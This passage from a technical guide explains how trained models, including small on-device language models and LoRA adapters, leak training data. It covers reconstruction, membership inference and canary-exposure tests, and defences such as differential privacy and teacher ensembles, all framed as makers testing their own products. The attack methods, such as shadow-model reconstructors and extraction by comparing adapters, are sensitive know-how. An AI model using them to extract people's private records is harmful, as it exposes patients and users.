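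Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training makes the attack less reliable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved reconstructions. Refael and colleagues' proof is about how far false training sets can be from the real one when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the data, while the attacker in Haim and colleagues' work knew the valid range of pixel values. Longer training is therefore not a reliable protection.

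### What a real attacker knows

The owner of a wearable has more prior knowledge of the training data than the image attack needed. The firmware shows how the device scales its readings, and public databases show what heartbeats look like. The owner can also record any number of traces from their own body. For a speech model, public recordings serve the same purpose, and the device's code shows how it turns sound into inputs for the network. Unless the maker builds a secret shift into the first layer's biases, the wearable has to apply it to every new reading, which would make it hard to hide.

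A prior can help reconstruction even if it contains no real examples. In *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. The standard attack's reconstructions drifted towards a blend of the two. Generating the guesses with an untrained convolutional network, which favours smooth, natural-looking images, reduced the error on a set of 50 digits from 0.464 to 0.285. Reconstructions from a heart classifier that ignores small shifts in time might be blurred in a similar way, and favouring realistic heartbeats might reduce some of the blurring.

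The proof by Refael and colleagues therefore offers little reassurance about medical or speech data. Knowing the valid range rules out absurd records but not averages of real ones. There is also little direct evidence on sensor data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports accurate reconstruction of time series, but from data structures released for analysis, not from a network's weights.

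### An attacker who knows every record but one

The maker can test against a very well-informed attacker instead of guessing what real attackers know. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) assume that the attacker has the weights, the training method and every training record except one. Few real attackers know 1,999 of 2,000 patients' records, but if the best attack by someone with all this information fails, attackers who know less will fail too.

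For simple models, the missing record can be calculated from the weights and the known records. When a logistic regression is trained to its optimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient is minus the sum of the known ones. Suppose the known gradients add up to 0.4 for the model's constant term and to 4.8 and 20 for the weights on two readings. The missing patient's gradients are then −0.4, −4.8 and −20. As in gradient inversion, dividing by the constant's gradient gives the patient's readings, −4.8 / −0.4 = 12 and −20 / −0.4 = 50. This works whether or not the model is overfitted.

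Rebuilding a training record from a neural network's weights requires a learned attack. The attacker trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus a different extra record. The attacker then trains a second network, the reconstructor, to work out the extra record from a shadow model's weights, and applies it to the real model's weights.

Balle and colleagues counted the attack as successful if its average error was lower than that of the closest image the attacker already had. They tested a small digit classifier and a photograph classifier with about 55,000 weights, not much larger than the example classifier:

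| Setting | Error, digits | Error, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already has | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Model uses ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The digit classifier's accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point between training and new images, so a small gap again gave no protection. Keeping the starting weights secret gave the most protection. Without them, the attack on digits failed even with 5 million shadow models trained from varied starting weights. Adapting a public model removes this protection, and so does publishing training code with a fixed random seed.

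The maker can run this test by keeping 1,999 patients fixed and adding a different outside record for each shadow model. Balle and colleagues needed about 8,000 shadow models for digits and 10,000 for photographs before their reconstructions matched the target better than the closest known image did. Training 8,000 models at one minute each would take about five and a half days on one machine. The extra records can come from a public database, since photographs from a different collection worked almost as well. The shadow models should start from known weights if the product does, and from fresh random weights if it doesn't. The maker then trains 100 more models, each with a different held-out patient, and checks how closely the reconstructor recovers those patients. If the attack fails, a better reconstructor might still succeed.

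### Telling a real record from an invention

A realistic reconstruction may not match any training image. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) started reconstruction attacks from real photographs that were not in the network's training set. The attacks mostly returned those same photographs, even though the results fitted the weights well. In another test, the researchers compared five realistic reconstructions with the training images. Four matched closely and one did not, and nobody could have identified the false one without seeing the training set.

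The maker has the training set and can compare each reconstruction with traces from 2,000 training patients and 2,000 similar patients held out of training. The maker should first align the traces in time, because a small shift can make two copies of the same heartbeat look different. If the attack only produces plausible made-up heartbeats, the closest match should be a training patient about half the time, which usually means between 40 and 60 of 100 distinct reconstructions. If 80 were closest to training patients, the attack would be recovering information about them.

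If a rebuilt trace closely matches a patient's record, the maker should repeat the attack on a model trained without that patient. If the same trace appears again, it came from the prior or the starting guess. The maker should also vary the starting guesses, since a trace that appears repeatedly from unrelated guesses is more likely to come from the weights.

Outsiders can't make these comparisons, but they can run a membership test on each reconstruction. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that a good enough membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack if the attacker designs the distribution the data comes from. The test's false-positive rate must be on the order of δ²/n², where n is the number of training records and δ sets the chance of outputting a false record. For 2,000 patients and δ = 0.1, this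 is about 1 in 400 million, ignoring constants. The LiRA tests on images used false-positive rates no lower than 1 in 100,000. An attacker who already has another recording of the patient can check a reconstruction more easily, by seeing whether the two traces match.

The maker must also decide how close a reconstruction has to be to count as a leak. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which the background is wrong but a car's number plate is readable. For a heart trace, the equivalent might be a noisy copy that still shows a rare condition, so an average error over all 256 readings could miss the harm. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) notes that even invented records can show an attacker what sort of data to expect in the training set, which for a clinic could mean the conditions it treats.

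## Testing on-device language models for memorised text

Recovering a heart trace from a classifier takes a long search, and the result may still not be a real trace. A language model can be easier to attack because its normal output is text, like its training data. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or single character). The device picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model has memorised a private message, someone who types the first few words may get the rest word for word.

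Even a very small language model can memorise and reproduce text from its training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a model with about 600,000 weights on 5 MB of financial news, plus one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the sentence up to the third digit, the model supplied the other six. At one byte per weight, that model would fit on a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash.

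*Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) describes typical keyboard models as n-gram models of at most 10 MB, which are tables of short word sequences and their frequencies. Such a table contains verbatim pieces of its training text, so the maker can search it directly. Microsoft's SwiftKey later moved some languages to small neural networks trained on users' typing, according to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025). Phones can now run much larger models. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an app that offers Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6 GB model with about 2.6 billion weights, on phones with at least 8 GB of working memory.

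### Planting a secret and ranking it

A maker can't list every secret in its users' messages, so Carlini and colleagues measure memorisation with planted ones, called canaries. The maker adds a sentence such as "my door code is 482913" to the training text, with the digits picked at random, and trains a test model with the product's exact settings. It then calculates how likely the model finds the sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks the codes. The exposure of the planted code is

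exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

If the planted code ranks tenth, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 10 = 19.9 − 3.3 = 16.6 bits. An attacker who tries codes in the model's order finds it on the tenth guess, instead of after about 500,000 random guesses. A code that ranks first has the maximum exposure, 19.9 bits. A code the model has never seen ranks in the middle on average, and *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives its exposure as about 1.

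A code that the model never saw in training can also rank high by luck. Its chance of reaching an exposure of e bits is 1 in 2^e, which is about 1 in 100,000 for 16.6 bits but 1 in 32 for 5 bits. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) reports only the highest exposure among ten six-digit codes, each planted 20 times. At least one of ten unseen codes would reach 5 bits about 27% of the time, so the maker should report all ten values.

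A model may not print a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates and was about 15 times as likely as the next one. The planted number began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0. Someone who typed only the opening words and accepted each top suggestion would therefore have missed the number, though an attacker who searched several branches could find it. The maker should report both the exposure and whether the model produces the secret.

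Carlini and colleagues found that the wording around the secret made little difference. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) report in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that other choices matter much more. They planted four-digit codes in emails and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, to rewrite the emails. Codes that appeared twice had clearly higher exposure than unseen codes when other codes in the same run appeared up to 64 times, but not when every code appeared only twice. A few appearances late in training could also leave a stronger trace than many early ones.

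Whether the code appeared in the model's input had the largest effect. If the draft email contained the code, the model learned to copy it and often could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. The model had to memorise the code when it was hidden in the draft and appeared only in the finished email. A keyboard model must do the same to predict a phone number that first appears in a message, because it has no earlier text to copy the number from. Its maker should plant codes about as often as real secrets recur, spread them through training, and leave them out of the test prompts.

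### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, summarises 2023 research in which the amount of text that researchers could extract grew steadily with the logarithms of model size, prompt length, and the number of times a passage appeared in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and the extraction method.

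*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a test of Google's Gemma models that uses about a million training passages. The tester gives the model 50 tokens from a passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Every Gemma version trained without differential privacy reproduced some text, but each generation reproduced less than the one before. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model with 1 billion weights memorised less than those with 4, 12 and 27 billion, which differed little from one another. Approximate copies were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test that counts only exact matches misses most of the copying. An automated scan found no personal information in the memorised output.

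Repetition is a weaker predictor of extraction for names in medical records. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. Extraction rose sharply as they lengthened the prompt from 25 to 50 tokens, but little beyond that. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) adds that the benefit of a longer prompt depends heavily on where the prompt sits in the context window, the text the model can take into account. The maker should therefore test several prompt lengths and positions.

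### Quantised and pruned language models

Most phone models use 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Sasi tested Pythia, a family of open models with published lists of the passages they have memorised. Each test gave the model 32 tokens of a passage and required the next 32 to match exactly. The table compares quantised models with the originals. Predictive ability is the ratio of their perplexities, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

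| Weights in the model | Memorised passages kept at 8 bits | Memorised passages kept at 4 bits | Predictive ability kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 97% | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% | 96% |

Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of what they memorised. That conclusion rests mostly on the largest model, since the middle one kept less than the smallest. Damage from rounding fits the figures better, because the two small models that lost many passages also became much worse at predicting text. A maker would probably look for a less damaging 4-bit method before shipping them, and that method might preserve more memorised text too. Exact matching also misses partial leaks. The 410-million-weight model got about 12 of the 32 tokens right on average before its first mistake, which could be enough for a name and a phone number.

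*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, substantially reduced copying of memorised text while the models still predicted text well. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced copying further but made the model much worse at predicting text. In GPT-2-XL, perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 10 to 147.

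### Fine-tuning on private messages

The low copying rates for small Gemma models come from pretraining, where each passage is one among billions. A maker that fine-tunes such a model on private messages uses far less text and often trains on it several times. Carlini and colleagues planted a phrase 10,000 times among a billion training sequences for Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails, and the phrase's exposure reached only 10. But a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs reached the same exposure for a secret planted once, and memorised the secret completely when it was planted four times. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because exposure peaked at about the point where the model predicted new text best.

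Many makers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + s × B × A,

where B and A are two thin tables and s is a fixed number. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 4 columns and A 4 rows. The maker then trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

Even a small adapter can memorise secrets in its training data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained an adapter for a model with 0.5 billion weights and planted random eight-digit numbers in the training data, each containing 26.4 bits of information. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. In the last case, 2.6 bits were missing, so the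 model typically gave the right number a probability of about 1 in 6. Reinforcement learning stored none of the planted numbers, because it rewards answers the model already produces, and the model never produced these numbers.

In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights on records of computer vulnerabilities. They planted 20 identifiers, such as network addresses, ten times each and ranked each one among 101 candidates. Average exposure ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 bits out of a possible 6.7, so a planted identifier typically ranked between third and ninth. One of the models, VaultGemma, was pretrained with differential privacy, but this did not protect the records added during fine-tuning.

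Exposure fell by about 2 bits when Kapelinski and Kreutz used larger batches and 4-bit weights. They attribute most of this to the smaller number of weight updates, since stopping ordinary training after 300 updates instead of 2,400 had a similar effect. But at four records per update, 300 updates cover only 1,200 of the 3,200 records. The model therefore also saw each secret far less often, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of fewer updates.

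Leakage was milder in tests on real medical records. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports and prompted them with the 50 tokens before a patient's name. Llama 3.2 1B produced the right name once both before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Fine-tuning raised the number of extracted names more consistently in models with fewer than 4 billion weights than in those with 8 to 12 billion. The names were in the reports but not in the answers that the models learned to write, whereas a keyboard model learns to predict every word of a message.

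A small pretrained model fine-tuned on private messages is more likely to leak them than its size suggests. The size of the fine-tuning set and the number of times each secret appears in it are better guides to this risk than the number of weights.

### What an adapter file reveals

Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per adapter weight in their main experiments. Their adapter for the 0.5-billion-weight model has 2.2 million weights, so even at 2 bits each it could hold 4.4 million bits. If a short message takes 200 bits beyond what the original model can predict, the adapter could store 22,000 messages.

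Wang and Li (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 texts from each. When they repeated every training record 20 times, full fine-tuning of the smallest model produced paraphrases of training text in more than half of its output, while fine-tuning with adapters produced almost none. However, they gave the models no opening words from the records, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker who has part of a message could extract. They also adapted only the attention layers. Tan and colleagues found that adapters there store about a third less per weight than adapters of similar size on the fully connected layers, and in one model less than a quarter as much.

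Training details can also change the result. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation in adapters after 20 passes over the data, but much less when the training program joined short records into long sequences.

An adapter works only with its original model, which is usually public. An attacker can therefore compare the model's predictions with and without the adapter, much as they could compare an original model with its compressed copy. Messages that the adapter makes much easier to predict were probably in its training set. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons in membership tests on Llama 2 adapters and reached areas under the curve of 0.72 to 0.78, even though they chose training settings that limit overfitting.

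The same comparison can produce text. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' predictions at every token. It recovered facts from the fine-tuning data using vague openings, without access to the weights or any knowledge of the subject, though the models it attacked had been fine-tuned on a narrow topic. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the two sets of weights to pick public documents that resemble the fine-tuning data. A news classifier trained on their selection was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. This can reveal what the private data was about, but it doesn't recover the messages.

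According to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an iPhone 17 Pro can train an adapter for a 3-billion-weight model on a user's history of 405 records, using about half a battery charge. An app that backs up or shares the adapter may be sharing part of that history.

### What counts as a positive finding

A model may produce a message from its training data because it memorised the message, because the prompt revealed it, or because it was easy to guess. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address. The researchers therefore counted only addresses they found in the training data. GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 such addresses from 5,000 blank email headers.

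Finding a model's output in its training set does not prove that the model memorised it. In the hospital study, Llama 3.2 1B produced names from the records 1,940 times before it had trained on them, presumably because many patients have common names. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 32 billion weights on Wikipedia articles. The model correctly continued 7.5% of training passages for 10 tokens, but also 1.8% of passages that were not in its training data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore no better than guesses.

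Their remedy is to run the same test on matched controls. The maker holds back messages of the same length, from the same source, and checks that no near-copies remain in the training set. It scores every message by the probability the model gives to the true continuation, then calculates for each training message

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1).

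If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as a training message, p = 5 / 1,000 = 0.5%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the message counts as memorised. With 99 controls the smallest possible p is 1%, so a stricter test needs more controls. The rate applies to each message separately, so a maker that tests 10,000 messages should expect about 100 false positives even if the model memorised none. A message that the test does not flag may still be in the weights, because another prompt might make the model produce it.

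The controls also expose bad prompts. If the prompt contains the secret or asks the model to repeat a text, controls score as high as training messages and the test detects no memorisation. For a fine-tuned model, the maker should also run the same prompts on the original model. *FictionalQA* (2025) gives an example using invented documents. Before training, the models completed almost none of them. After training, they completed the documents they had seen but still almost none of those held back.

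Cooper and colleagues call memorised text "extractable" only if the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. That standard is too lenient for short secrets on a device, because a buyer who has copied the weights can rank all million door codes just as the maker did, with no limit on queries. A planted code with an exposure of 16.6 bits is therefore a positive finding even if no prompt makes the model print it.

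## Training the model so that it holds less about individuals

Encryption and readout protection stop helping once someone has copied the weights. Changes to the training data or method keep working after a theft, because an attacker can't extract information the weights don't hold. The maker should therefore consider these changes before any protection on the device, starting with the cheapest.

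### Changes to the data and the network

The maker can begin by removing whatever the model doesn't need. If the example classifier is as accurate with 128 readings as with 256, the shorter traces leave less to reconstruct. If a rhythm class has only one patient, model inversion could return something close to that patient's trace. Merging the class into a broader one reduces this risk, but the wearable can no longer identify the condition.

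Removing duplicates takes very little effort and helps because models memorise repeated records more strongly, as Tan and colleagues found with their adapters. Copies of a heart trace may differ by a small shift or a little noise, so the maker should align the traces and inspect pairs that correlate unusually well. This can also reveal patients registered twice under different numbers.

Public data can replace some or all of the patients' data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' phones for Google's keyboard (*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, concludes that the subject of the pretraining data matters more than the pretraining method.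 That favours public heart recordings over unrelated signals for the example classifier. However, reconstruction attacks work better when the attacker knows the starting weights, so the maker can pretrain its own network on the public recordings from a secret random start and keep the pretrained weights unpublished.

Synthetic traces can still expose individuals, because a generator trained on the 2,000 records may reproduce some of them. The classifier would then learn from those copies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, recommends training the generator with differential privacy. The maker can then train any number of classifiers on the output without weakening the privacy guarantee.

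A smaller network may also help. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that the number of patients an attacker could reliably identify rose substantially with model capacity. If a network with half the weights is as accurate on new patients, the maker should ship the smaller one.

Stopping training earlier can prevent some memorisation with little loss of accuracy. Suppose that between 30 and 200 passes over the data, accuracy rises from 91.8% to 92.0% on new patients and from 94% to 100% on training patients. The gap grows from 2.2 to 8 percentage points, which by Feldman's measure is equivalent to 116 more memorised labels. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2018 proof by Yeom and colleagues that this gap can limit an attacker's advantage. A small gap still doesn't protect every patient,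 because the early part of training largely determines which records become highly vulnerable.

*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* also lists dropout and weight decay as defences against memorisation. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Weight decay needs more caution, since Buzaglo and colleagues found that it made training images easier to reconstruct.

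### Distillation and teacher ensembles

A manufacturer can keep the model trained on patient data (the teacher) in-house and ship a student model trained only on the teacher's outputs for public traces. As with ordinary distillation, the student can still learn something about the patients from those outputs. Using an ensemble of teachers reduces this leakage by making each output depend less on any one patient.

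The maker could divide the 2,000 patients among 20 teachers, 100 patients each, and have each one classify a public trace. If 17 vote for a normal rhythm and 3 for an irregular one, the student learns "normal". Each patient influences only one teacher and so can change at most one vote, which is too few to change this result. One vote could change the result of a 10 to 10 tie, so the maker adds random noise to the counts before picking the winner.

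A useful formal guarantee is hard to reach this way with only 2,000 patients. By the standard calculation, labelling 500 public traces at an epsilon of 8 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 19 votes on each count, and there are only 20 teachers. More refined calculations give a smaller epsilon for the same noise when the teachers agree strongly, but they work best with hundreds of teachers, and 200 teachers would have only 10 patients each. The labels are least accurate for rare conditions. If only one patient has a condition, 19 of the 20 teachers are trained without an example of it and will outvote the one trained with it.

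Other designs distil through synthetic data or use fewer teachers. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy losses of 2.3% and 5.7% on two tasks with face photographs, at an epsilon of 10. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), each of two teachers trains with differential privacy on half the total epsilon, and the halves add up to that total when both learn from the same patients.

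### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares training with a patient's record and training without it. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ by that one record, and let S be any set of possible models. Private training must satisfy

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many models. If epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) are both 0, the patient's record doesn't change the chance of producing any particular model, so no one can tell from the weights whether the record was used. Delta allows for rare failures. It should be far below 1 in 2,000, because a maker could publish one of 2,000 records in full, chosen at random, and still satisfy the definition with δ = 1/2,000. The calculations here use δ = 0.00001.

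The definition directly limits membership inference. If S contains the models for which an attacker would call the patient a member, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

For the example classifier at a false-positive rate of 1%:

- With ε = 1, the limit is 2.718 × 1% + 0.001% ≈ 2.7%. The best possible attack finds about 54 of the 2,000 patients, and guessing finds 20.
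- With ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 × 1%, or 2,981%. Since no attack can find more than 100% of the patients, this rules out nothing.

An epsilon of 8 does give some protection at much lower false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.001%, an attacker can correctly flag at most about 3% of the patients. But an insurer that tested two million customers at that rate would wrongly flag only 20 people and could correctly flag up to 60 patients.

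### How private training works

The usual method changes each update of the weights. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies it to conversations between doctors and patients, describes the main operations as clipping, adding noise and accounting:

1. Pick a random batch of records and calculate a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
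3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the update to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen epsilon.

If C = 1 and a patient's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. No patient can now change the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

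The amount of noise depends on epsilon (ε) and the number of updates. If the maker uses all 2,000 records in each of 100 updates, the noise multiplier σ must be about 6 for ε = 8 and about 37 for ε = 1. Across 43,328 weights, the noise in each update has a typical length of σ × C × √43,328 ≈ 208 × σ × C, where C is the clipping limit. That is about 1,250 × C at ε = 8 and 7,800 × C at ε = 1, while the clipped gradients add up to at most 2,000 × C. The noise partly cancels over the 100 updates, so the model can still learn, but the signal is much weaker relative to the noise at ε = 1.

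With 4,000 patients, the largest possible signal would double and the noise would stay the same. Large datasets therefore suit private training better than small ones. Computing power is a smaller obstacle for tiny models. *How to DP-fy Your Data* says private training needs much larger batches and far more computation, but in the example, separate gradients for all 2,000 patients take up only 347 MB.

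*DataGuard* (2026) explains that the guarantee still holds after any later processing that doesn't use the patients' data again. The maker can therefore round the finished weights to 8 bits without raising epsilon. Retraining after pruning, or using patients' records to choose how to round, uses the data again and must count towards the privacy budget. Trying out many training settings on the patients' data must count too, although Xu and colleagues left a modest amount of such tuning out of their calculation. Tuning on public heart recordings uses none of the budget.

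### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

A single pair of epsilon and delta summarises the guarantee loosely. In the example with 100 updates on all the records, the exact limit is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √T / σ),

where T is the number of updates and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives 2.0% for ε = 1 and about 25% for ε = 8. The maker should therefore calculate the limit from its own training settings, because the stated epsilon of 8 alone would suggest that it has no protection at all.

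Even this tighter limit assumes an attacker who knows every other record and sees the noisy result of every update. It also assumes that the patient's gradient always reaches the maximum length and points in a direction no other patient's does. Someone who buys the wearable sees only the final weights, and most patients' gradients resemble other patients' gradients.

Measured attacks can be far less accurate than the formal limit allows. Fu and colleagues trained an image classifier at an epsilon of 5, which allows an attack to be right up to e^5 / (1 + e^5) = 99.3% of the time when half the candidates are members. Their two attacks were right 51.2% and 50.4% of the time. Other attacks might be right more often, and only the formal limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

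Private training may not reduce measured leakage. *Translating theory into practice* reports that it sometimes increased leakage in medical image datasets with very uneven classes. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which limits how much can leak but doesn't ensure less leakage than ordinary training. The maker should run the same membership tests on a privately trained model as on any other, and check the results separately for patients with rare rhythms.

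### When people supply many records

The example classifier has one record per patient, so protecting a record also protects the person. A speech model may have hundreds of clips from each speaker, and a heart monitor may cut a day's recording into thousands of traces. A guarantee that covers single records is much weaker for a person with 10 of them. An epsilon of 1 for each record becomes 10 for the person, and a delta of 0.00001 grows to about 0.13.

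Knolle and colleagues compared per-record and per-patient protection on heart traces, using a network with 1.9 million weights. They checked whether training on a patient's older traces changed the model's predictions for that patient's later ones. With per-record protection, they still detected changes for a substantial share of later traces at an epsilon of 1. With per-patient protection, they found at most two affected traces at any epsilon from 1 to 1,000. An epsilon of 1,000 gives no practical guarantee, so this is another case where measured leakage fell far below the theoretical limit.

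The simplest way to protect individuals is to keep only one record per person, as Knolle and colleagues did. This discards data, and they note that it probably made private training look less accurate than it needs to be. The maker can instead combine the gradients from all of one person's records and clip the total. Neither method fully protects a patient who is registered twice, or relatives with similar heart traces.

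### The cost in accuracy

Results on small medical datasets vary with the method. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of less than 5% at an epsilon of 1 on DermaMNIST, a set of small images of skin lesions. Its method adds noise to the images instead of the gradients and was more accurate than a standard private training method with the same network.

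That figure is encouraging, but it may hide a drop in accuracy on rare lesions, where accuracy matters most. DermaMNIST has about 7,000 training images, and roughly two thirds of the set shows ordinary moles, so a model could miss most of the rare lesions and still have high overall accuracy. Clipping affects rare cases in particular because unusual records tend to have the longest gradients, which clipping shortens the most. Knolle and colleagues also found that diagnostic performance fell as protection became stricter, although one of their datasets covers 1.8 million patients.

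With only 2,000 patients, the example classifier could lose considerably more accuracy. The maker should train versions at several settings, such as epsilons of 1, 3 and 8, and compare them with an ordinary model on new patients, both overall and for each rhythm. If even an epsilon of 8 makes the model too poor at detecting rare rhythms, the maker will have to rely on the simpler measures or find more data.

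### Defences on quantised models

Fu and colleagues also tested whether defences still work after quantisation, and concluded that existing defences give quantised models little additional protection and make them less accurate. Their results support only part of this conclusion. The table shows how often two attacks correctly judged whether an example was in the training data of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 50%. Adversarial regularisation penalises the model during training when a simulated attacker can recognise training examples. The 4-bit figures are for PyTorch's standard quantiser.

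| Defence | Attack on scores, 32 bits | Attack on scores, 4 bits | Attack using weights, 32 bits | Attack using weights, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 79.4% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Dropout, 15% of units | 55.6% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Dropout, 20% of units | 51.2% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 53.3% | 51.2% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 51.2% | 50.1% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
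| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

Every defence reduced the accuracy of attacks on the 4-bit model to between 50% and 53%, so the defences added a lot of protection beyond quantisation. Quantisation added little protection to a model that already had a defence. This makes sense, because an attack that is right 51% of the time is already barely better than guessing.

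The evidence about accuracy is also limited, because Fu and colleagues measured it on the training images. Any defence against memorisation is likely to reduce accuracy on those images, and a model that falls from 100% to 90% on them may be just as accurate as before on new ones. Differential privacy reduced training accuracy the most and 15% dropout the least, but a maker needs the same comparison on new patients.

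The experiment covers one network and one dataset, and it reports only average attack accuracy under the defences, which can hide a few badly exposed people. The attack on scores is poor at finding them, because at a false-positive rate of 1% it found only 0.7% of the undefended model's members, while random guessing would find about 1%. Fu and colleagues did not report how the stronger RMIA attack performs against the defended models. The dropout results are therefore a good reason to try dropout on the example classifier, but the full membership test is still needed afterwards.

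### Deployed models with stated guarantees

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the clearest case of private training for small models on real devices. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google began training keyboard models on users' phones in 2017 and added formal privacy guarantees in 2022. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had deployed more than twenty private models, each with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. All of Gboard's next-word prediction networks had a privacy guarantee, and Google required one for future launches of its keyboard language models.

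Each training round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones. The system clipped each phone's whole update before adding noise, so the privacy guarantee covers everything a person typed on one device. For seven models that rank possible words, epsilon ranged from 5.1 for Russian to 9.6 for European Portuguese, at a delta of one in ten billion. The Portuguese model had the fewest users, about 830,000, so each phone had to take part more often.

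The loss in usefulness was small. In live tests, five European next-word models clearly beat the older n-gram models they replaced. The US English model roughly matched a network trained without privacy protection, with users picking its suggestions 0.39% less often. The keyboard had millions of users to learn from, though, so these results are weak evidence of how useful a model trained privately on data from 2,000 patients would be.

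*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newer system. Phones upload encrypted training data that only isolated processors on Google's servers can decrypt. A public log lists the programs allowed to use the data, so outsiders can check how those programs add noise. This shifts trust from the phone to the server hardware, whose isolation has known weaknesses.

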